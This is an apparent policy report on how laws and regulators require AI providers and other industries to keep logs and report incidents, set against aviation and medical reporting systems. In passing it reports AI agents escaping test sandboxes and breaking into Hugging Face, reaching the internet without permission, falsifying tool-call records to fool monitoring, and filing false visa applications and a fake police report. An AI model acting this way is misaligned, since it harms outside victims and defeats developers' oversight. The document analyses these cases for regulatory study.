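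On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. According to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same information as now, but to the SEC or a contractor it chooses, and Congress would fund the SEC's costs. However, the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which will probably pass them on to brokers. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* adds that the SEC still considers the log necessary and blames many of its troubles on divided control among 29 owners. The proposal is open for public comment, and Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

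### Logs that cloud and network companies must keep

Some companies that host AI models are already legally required to keep logs. In India, this requirement comes from *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued by CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. CERT-In explained that service providers sometimes lacked the information it needed to investigate cyber incidents or could not readily produce it. Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies must therefore log all their computer systems and store the logs in India for a rolling 180 days. They must give CERT-In these logs when they report an incident or whenever CERT-In orders it.

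Cloud companies must also keep each customer's verified name, contact details, stated purpose and assigned network addresses for five years after the customer leaves. This resembles the identity check on hosts' customers that Egan and Heim proposed, and it applies however much computing power the customer uses. A victim who has a network address and a time could, through CERT-In, trace an agent to the account that ran it. Companies must also synchronise their clocks with official time servers so that such matching is possible. Internet Society (2022) notes that cloud companies operating in several countries may use another accurate time source if it does not deviate from the official one.

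The duty is expensive for foreign companies, which may have to rent Indian servers just to store logs, as Linklaters points out in *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*. Several virtual private network (VPN) providers, whose customers pay for anonymity, removed their servers from India in 2022 to avoid collecting the required customer records.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to log network operations and security events, and to keep the logs for at least six months. "Network operator" covers almost any organisation that runs a network or provides a service through one. Operators must also assist the police and state security agencies, so the state has wide access to these logs.

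The European Union's rule is more specific about what logs should contain, but it lets companies decide how long to keep them. The regulation, adopted in October 2024 under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, applies to cloud companies, data centres, search engines, social networks and some other digital services. Their logs should include, where appropriate, traffic in and out of the network, changes to users' permissions, administrators' actions, and any time someone stops or pauses a log. Companies must protect the logs from alteration and review them for unusual trends. National authorities can ask for the logs when they supervise a company.

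The reference to outgoing traffic matters for AI because Anthropic lacked that record for its test machines. But none of the three regimes mentions prompts or a model's answers. A host could probably comply by logging when a customer's software sent a request, how large it was and which account paid for it. Such a log would help to identify the hotel whose agent cancelled the bookings, but would contain nothing about why the agent did it.

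### Known variables and other people's words

Engineers know before take-off which quantities describe a flight. Some fields in an AI log can also be specified in advance, including the model version, sampling settings, permissions, tool calls and results. A regulator could add to this fixed list whenever an investigation fails because a field is missing. Aviation's list has needed repeated revision, so the AI list belongs in technical rules that a regulator can amend rather than in a statute, which would be too slow to change.

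Aircraft flight recorders log a set list of measurements, such as altitude. A log of an AI model's behaviour has to contain the full text of prompts and replies, because nobody can say in advance which sentence will turn out to matter. Most of that text is what people wrote to the model, and unlike an aircraft's altitude, it may reveal private details about their illnesses, debts or clients.

The cockpit voice recorder is a better precedent for this part. It suggests separate access rules for the technical fields and the text. Investigators could read both after an incident, and the public only the relevant extracts. But a voice recorder covers a few professionals who know about it, for some hours at most, whereas a provider's log covers millions of people, often for weeks, and many of them have never heard of it. The FAA's promise not to use the recording in penalty cases also protects individual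 pilots. Extending that promise by law to a provider's whole log would take away the regulator's main evidence against the company.

The car recorder saves storage by keeping almost nothing until a crash. This works because a crash almost always comes with a signal that a sensor can measure. Anomalous behaviour has no such signal, and any detector's false alarms would far outnumber the real cases in public use. A narrower trigger could work for saving bulky material, such as a copy of a machine's memory. For example, a connection from an agent's machine to an address outside its permitted list is about as easy to detect as a collision. The text log would still have to run all the time.

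Retention periods in these industries depend partly on how quickly people notice that something has gone wrong:

| Record | Normal retention period | When people usually notice |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data | Last 25 hours; at least 60 days after a serious accident | At once |
| Car recorder | Seconds around a crash; locked if an airbag fires | At once |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Three years | A crash at once, manipulation perhaps much later |
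| Cloud and network logs | 180 days in India, six months in China, the company's choice in the EU | Often after weeks or months |
| AI services that keep all text | 30 days | After 9 days to about seven months in the cases of 2026 |

AI providers keep text long enough to investigate incidents that are noticed quickly, but their incidents have taken as long to discover as network intrusions. The Indian or Chinese retention period would have covered the Medicare portal incident and the spring tests. It would have been slightly too short for Anthropic's January 2026 incident, which the company found in August.

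The approach to data ownership used for cars is harder to apply to AI logs. A car's data mostly concern its driver, and the owner is easy to identify. The hotel's log contains the guest's words, the hotel's instructions and the details of eleven people who never wrote to the agent. If the law gave the log to the hotel as the paying customer, those people would have no claim to it, and the hotel, which may be at fault, would control the evidence.

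Like the SEC in 2010, investigators of AI agents cannot link the records that one event leaves at several companies. Requiring every company to use common run numbers and synchronised clocks could provide most of the benefit of a central database while leaving the records where they are. The SEC's central log took 14 years to complete, even though it holds orders in a standard format, and a central store of AI conversations would be far more intrusive and a valuable target for thieves. The SEC has itself moved towards leaving records in place for investors' identities, which now stay with brokers until a regulator asks for them.

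A regulator would then depend on quick answers. Brokers normally have ten business days to respond to the SEC's electronic requests for customer data, which would be too slow to help a company with an agent still inside its systems. India's directions allow CERT-In to set the deadline and to demand information in close to real time, which would work much better while an agent is still running.

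## What AI laws and bills require providers to record and report

India and China require AI companies to keep logs only because they are network operators. Laws written specifically for AI are newer. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. At the federal level, the United States has only statements and proposals.

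None of these statutes requires a company to report a model's behaviour just because it is unexplained. A company generally has to report only after a model has done serious harm. California officials say OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to report the attack in Europe.

| Rule | Who is covered | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Records | Maximum penalty | In force |
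|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI in sensitive uses | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure; national authority | Automatic event logs, at least six months | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Developers, normally above 10²⁵ training operations | Serious incident | Without undue delay; AI Office | Documentation of incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
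| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; AI Office | Incident documentation, five years | None of its own | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Unredacted versions of published documents, five years | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
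| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's | 72 hours; state authorities | Modelled on California's framework | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million | Beginning of 2027 |
| White House statement | All AI developers | Security breaches | Immediately; authorities and those affected | None stated | None named | October 2026, not a statute |

In the AI Act, a *provider* is the company that develops a system or model and places it on the market. A cloud host that serves another company's model is usually not a provider in this sense.

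### Europe's log duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging duty applies to *high-risk* systems, a category based on what a system is used for rather than how capable its model is. It includes systems that sort job applications, score borrowers or help run an electricity grid, and those built into products that already need a safety check, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot situations in which a system may become dangerous, and let both the provider and the deployer monitor its performance.

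Article 12 lists specific log fields for only one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. For every other high-risk use, the Act states the log's purpose but doesn't specify its contents. A recruiter could argue that times and error codes are enough, and a regulator would have to show that they are not. A technical standard with a fixed list of fields would prevent many such disputes.

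Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. A host that is neither a provider nor a deployer has no duty under these articles, even if it holds the most complete logs.

None of the 2026 break-ins involved a high-risk system. The hotel's booking agent wouldn't count as one either, so the hotel could run it under the Act without keeping any log.

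The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The high-risk rules also contain a reporting duty, in Article 73. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines on this duty for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. Its counterexample is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. A provider that examined only its own algorithm's log might find nothing wrong. The delay gives the Commission time to correct the guidelines.

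### Serious incidents with the largest models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Article 55 requires providers of these models to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty, which has applied since August 2025, covers what a company learns about an incident but does not require a running log of what its models do.

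Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have two days to send a first report about disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should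 describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day period would have ended on 25 July. At the end of July, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If that briefing counted as a first report, OpenAI met the deadline easily. Anthropic had found its three cases by 24 July and published on 30 July, so its briefing could have come just before or just after the fifth day.

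The late May observations of the message board and the unauthorised internet access would not have started this period. No outsider was yet known to have been harmed, so there was no serious incident to report. Article 55 also does not require providers to notify the victim. In the Medicare case, a report to the AI Office would have helped Services Australia only if the office had passed it on.

Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this covers only what the company has gathered about an incident. Many providers keep logs for 30 days, and if a company deletes the activity log before anyone notices the incident, it has no log to include in that documentation.

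### Whether the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident in Europe

A narrow reading of the definition in Article 3(49) excludes the attack. The attack did not kill or injure anyone or shut down critical infrastructure. The agents reached internal datasets and credentials, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that customers' models, datasets and packages were otherwise unaffected, which makes it hard to argue that the attack seriously harmed property. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the attack.

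They cite *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), which reaches a different conclusion about this case. It holds that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give the Commission's interpretation. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which do not bind courts, count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although Article 3(49) does not list them.

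The word "indirectly" also gives a broad reading some support. Stolen credentials can lead to later harm, and a leak of personal data could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. But those arguments need evidence of what followed from the intrusion, and a company will rarely have that evidence within five days of discovering the intrusion.

The broad reading seems better for OpenAI, because the company signed a code that sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and names cyberattacks as an example. OpenAI could hardly rely on that code to show compliance while denying that it describes an attack by the company's own agents. A developer that had not signed would have a stronger case for the narrow reading, because the Commission would have to persuade a court that the four listed results include a break-in with limited damage.

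### Whether the Act reaches models in testing

OpenAI has a second possible defence in Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers consider the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic to be outside the Act.

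A Commission official told Euronews that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this view, a company running an exempt test may have to report it if the model does something the company never intended. This makes sense as policy, since people outside the test cannot tell whether the agent in their systems is a product or an experiment. The text supports it less clearly, because "testing in real-world conditions" suggests a planned trial with real users, and OpenAI had planned a test without them.

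OpenAI's choice of models weakens the testing defence. One was unreleased, but the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a public product. The exclusion covers work done before a model reaches the market, so it seems unlikely to protect a later test of a model the company was already selling in Europe. The same point applies to Anthropic's older cases, because Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models involved. A court might still distinguish the commercial version from one running with its safeguards off.

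### The AI Office's information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, and first used them on 29 August. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Office sent one set of formal requests to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

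The Commission did not name the recipients of the first set of requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed in Dublin that the office had sent requests, without naming the recipients.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions cover how many incidents there have been, where these affected the EU and what the companies have since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are becoming technically harder to monitor. More than a year after the reporting duty began, it still had to ask how many incidents there were.

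Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. So far the Commission has found no breach and imposed no penalty.

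Unlike METR, a regulator with these powers can choose its own questions. But it can obtain only what a company has kept, and Article 55 does not require the company to keep its activity logs.

### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have begun to. They must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

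1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

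A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

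The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, but the damage was far below the required scale. The first and third kinds don't apply either, because nobody was hurt. The 24-hour deadline doesn't widen the duty, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of the state assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

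The fourth kind excludes only behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The exclusion would therefore not cover an agent that lied to its developer during a hacking test.

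Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR published its finding that agents had falsified some of their tool-call entries. This looks like a deceptive technique aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were only small trials and did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That may be right, but it is a judgement about risk, and the evidence for it was not public when the state announced its view. The vague final condition of the fourth kind is the most important phrase in the definition, because this is the only kind that a model can meet without hurting anyone.

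### What else reaches the state of California

The developer first decides whether an event meets the definition, and if it decides the event does not, the state may never learn of it. A large developer that fails to file a required report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

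The law also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, by default every three months. They must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An odd pattern seen in a test could therefore appear in a summary, but the law lets the company decide what to assess and how much detail to give.

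Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, and an outsider who doesn't know which model was responsible has little to report. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 Cal OES must publish yearly totals with the identifying details removed. Those totals will include few incidents if none meet the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

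The limits of these channels became clearer in November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. That figure came from the attorney general's investigation, and it is possible that none of those cases counted as critical safety incidents as officials read the term.

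CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rely on general rules that long predate frontier AI. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, so the 80 events remain the state's account of an admission whose terms are not public, and they may vary greatly in seriousness.

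OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models in training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### New York, Illinois and the triggers that lawmakers dropped

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cut the reporting period to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta write that both use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline matters only if an event is reportable. If both laws had been in force in July, the Hugging Face attack would probably still not have been clearly reportable, and whether it involved deception would have been as arguable as under California's law.

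Lawmakers in California and New York had earlier approved a reporting trigger based on a model's behaviour. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 both covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The event also had to show an increased risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or very large financial losses, but nobody had to have been hurt. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law.

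State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his first bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's text supports him. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and hundreds of agents breaking into a real business is fair evidence that something worse could happen. The late May message board would have been a less clear case. Agents were already doing things nobody had requested, but OpenAI could have argued that messages between them did not yet show an increased risk of mass harm.

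The old trigger would not have caught every anomaly either. The hotel agent's cancellations were unrequested, but they were not evidence of a coming catastrophe. Still, the old trigger was easier for developers to apply early, because a company can often tell within a day that no user asked for an action, whereas the full damage may take months to emerge.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can draw on. The law's high threshold is a weakness for that purpose, because a regulator could learn most from events that happen before a catastrophe.

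### Federal statements and proposals

The US executive branch has claimed the broadest duty, but on the weakest legal basis. On 4 October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* adds that the task force will review how companies report breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) to federal authorities.

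Its first test came when Anthropic reported incidents it had found in late September. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. One agent also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that officials processed none of the applications and that no government system was compromised.

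The task force responded that every company developing AI must report security breaches immediately and repair the damage, and that it would not tolerate late reports. It did not specify any penalties. On 17 October Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. These would be unnecessary if companies already had an enforceable duty to report, so the task force's response is better understood as a warning. Companies that want good relations with the government may comply, but a company that stayed silent would not have broken any reporting law that the task force named.

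Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page text has them promise to check their models through four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, outside auditors and reviews by their boards. The accord does not require them to record or report anomalous behaviour.

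Members of Congress and companies have also made proposals, including a House bill of 25 June, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic. House Democrats have asked for notice within 48 hours, the same deadline the European Code sets for disrupted infrastructure. None of this had created a general duty by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

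State law often requires a company that loses personal data to an intruder to notify the people affected, but a developer whose AI agent broke in has no comparable duty. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim may therefore have to disclose more than the developer.

Australia has proposed its own standards, but it had not yet imposed a reporting duty on AI developers when OpenAI offered in October to support one.

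### Behaviour that has harmed nobody

The next table applies the rules to four events of increasing seriousness. The first is the hotel agent's unexplained copying of its notes into an empty folder. The second is the message board and unauthorised internet access that OpenAI noticed in late May, judged by what the company knew then.

| Rule | Notes in an empty folder | Message board in May | Visa applications | Hugging Face attack |
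|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, narrow reading | No | No | No | No |
| Article 55 with the Commission's guidance and the Code | No | No report, perhaps an updated risk file | Probably not | Yes, if the Act reaches escaped test models |
| SB 53 | No | Only if it was deception that raised catastrophic risk | No | No, according to officials; arguable on deception |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | No | Arguable | Probably not | Probably |
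| White House statement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Definition proposed earlier | Record | Record and report | Record; report if unexplained and significant | Record and report if unexplained |

The Code comes closest to covering behaviour that has done no damage. Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes such reports as one part of a system in which incidents reveal where earlier evaluations fell short. A signatory must update its report when it has reason to believe that the justification no longer holds, and the Code lists near misses as one example of such a reason. An agent that reached the internet on its own in May would have undermined any claim that OpenAI's test environment was secure. But the company decides whether its justification still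 holds, and an updated report may come too late to help anyone the agent affects.

The White House statement covers the visa applications because they involved a government website, even though nobody was seriously harmed. But it applies only to breaches that affect someone outside the company. If an agent behaved just as strangely inside its developer's own network, the statement would not cover it, and the state laws would cover it only if it deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

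Article 12 will eventually ensure that a log exists when a high-risk system behaves oddly. If a recruiter's system began reordering candidates for no known reason in 2028, the log should hold those events for six months. The recruiter would not have to report the reordering unless it led to a serious incident, such as unlawful discrimination against applicants.

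## Incident reporting in other industries and how well it works

The reporting duties in AI law are too new to have a record of results. Aviation, medicine and road transport have collected reports for much longer, and their systems can be judged on whether people reported events, whether anyone found the causes, and whether practice changed. Systems often do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, American aviation regulators had years of data on helicopters passing close to airliners near Washington before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

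### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for aviation's best-known voluntary system and for California's AI law.

| Choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California's SB 53 |
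|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from events, or holding companies to account | Learning | Some of both |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | From a latent hazard to actual harm | Anything short of an accident | Almost always actual harm |
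| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes it | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or penalties | Alerts and a public database | Yearly public totals |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that fines it for them, so Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability. They suggest that a country may need a separate system for each.

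Data breach laws provide some of the best numerical evidence that reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), which found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to a state's attorney general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw breach complaints fall by 13.1 per cent. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, and a state that tightens its law may also be fighting fraud in other ways. Still, most reporting systems have no evidence of a fall in harm, and here a small change in what counts as a reportable breach seems to have made a large difference.

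### Voluntary reports in American aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

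The FAA paid for an incident reporting system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The agency asked NASA to run it because it recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by their own regulator, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened. An analyst removes anything that could identify the pilot and keeps the rest. In its 2011 circular *AC 00-46E*, the FAA promised not to seek the reports and stated that nobody had breached their confidentiality in more than 34 years.

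If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can use proof of the report to avoid a penalty. This is a *safe harbour*, a rule that limits penalties for those who report promptly and candidly. According to NASA, it applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years, and the report reaches NASA within ten days of the event. It does not cover accidents, crimes or events that show a pilot to be unfit to fly.

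NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and 266 from air traffic controllers. It issued 36 safety alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Nobody knows what share of all errors these reports represent. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that airlines and others report 91 per cent of collisions with wildlife, but that figure covers only one easily recognised kind of event, and the reports arrive through more than ten channels.

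The system is weaker at establishing causes. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports, so each is one person's account of what went wrong. NASA says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars inessential conversation during critical stages of a flight, and helped give rise to collision-avoidance equipment. These claims are plausible, but they don't measure lives saved, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

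American railways have a reporting system modelled on aviation's ASRS and also run by NASA. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The railway system had the same neutral operator and confidentiality as ASRS, but it lacked the industry's support, which the FAA had cultivated in aviation by involving airlines and unions in the design of ASRS from the start.

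### Mandatory reports in European aviation

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires reports of events that endanger an aircraft or people, or would if nobody corrected them. This covers many near misses, and a separate regulation lists the events that staff and companies must report. A company must inform the authority within 72 hours, which EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, counts from when the company becomes aware of the event. The company then has 30 days to send a preliminary analysis and normally three months from the first report to send a final one.

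These stages would suit AI incidents well. If the notice and the explanation had had separate deadlines, OpenAI could not have used its unfinished investigation to justify the delay in the Medicare case.

The regulation also protects people who report incidents. Under its principle of *just culture*, employers and authorities may not punish staff for honest mistakes, but may punish gross negligence and wilful violations.

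The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) is unusually useful because it tried to estimate what would have happened without the law. Its consultants projected the number of reports from earlier trends and air traffic. The actual number rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, well above the projection, so the law very probably increased reporting. The reports were also about 10 per cent more complete than they would have been without it.

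The evaluation found no comparable improvement in analysis or follow-up. National authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to study them. In one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after they sent it. Legal protection was also uneven. The Commission identified 11 countries that had not appointed the body meant to uphold just culture.

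The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but it had already been falling since 2014, and other safety measures were in force at the same time. The Commission says that it can draw "no firm conclusions", but also that the regulation contributed "to some extent". The first statement fits the evidence better. The estimated benefits exceed the costs by only 14 per cent, so a modest error could reverse that result. In 2018 the regulation cost the industry about €15.3 million.

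### Thousands of warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. FlightGlobal reported in March 2025 that investigators had found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport. That is about 13 a day. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

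The FAA had mostly reviewed such events one by one, asking whether somebody had broken a rule. An NTSB official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* said the agency therefore missed the pattern. She added that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA also failed to act on warnings from local controllers, and the Army took little part in safety reporting, so its safety staff did not notice that helicopters regularly flew above their permitted altitude. The NTSB included the failure to review available data in its finding on the probable cause.

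The investigation afterwards was far more thorough than anything the reports had prompted. According to Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the helicopter's voice recorder showed that its crew never heard the word "circling" in the controller's first warning. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. Only recordings could reveal that, but the reports could have shown the simpler and more useful fact that the helicopter route ran too close to the path of landing aircraft.

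An AI regulator could easily repeat the FAA's mistake. If it checks only whether each reported event met a legal threshold, as California officials did with the Hugging Face attack, it may dismiss twenty similar events one by one.

### Drugs and medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and many malfunctions associated with their devices. Doctors and patients may report but usually don't have to. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimates that manufacturers submit 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database under these rules.

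However, a manufacturer can report only the problems it hears about, and hospitals have often not reported them to anyone. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress then required hospitals to report the worst cases. For drugs, a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported.

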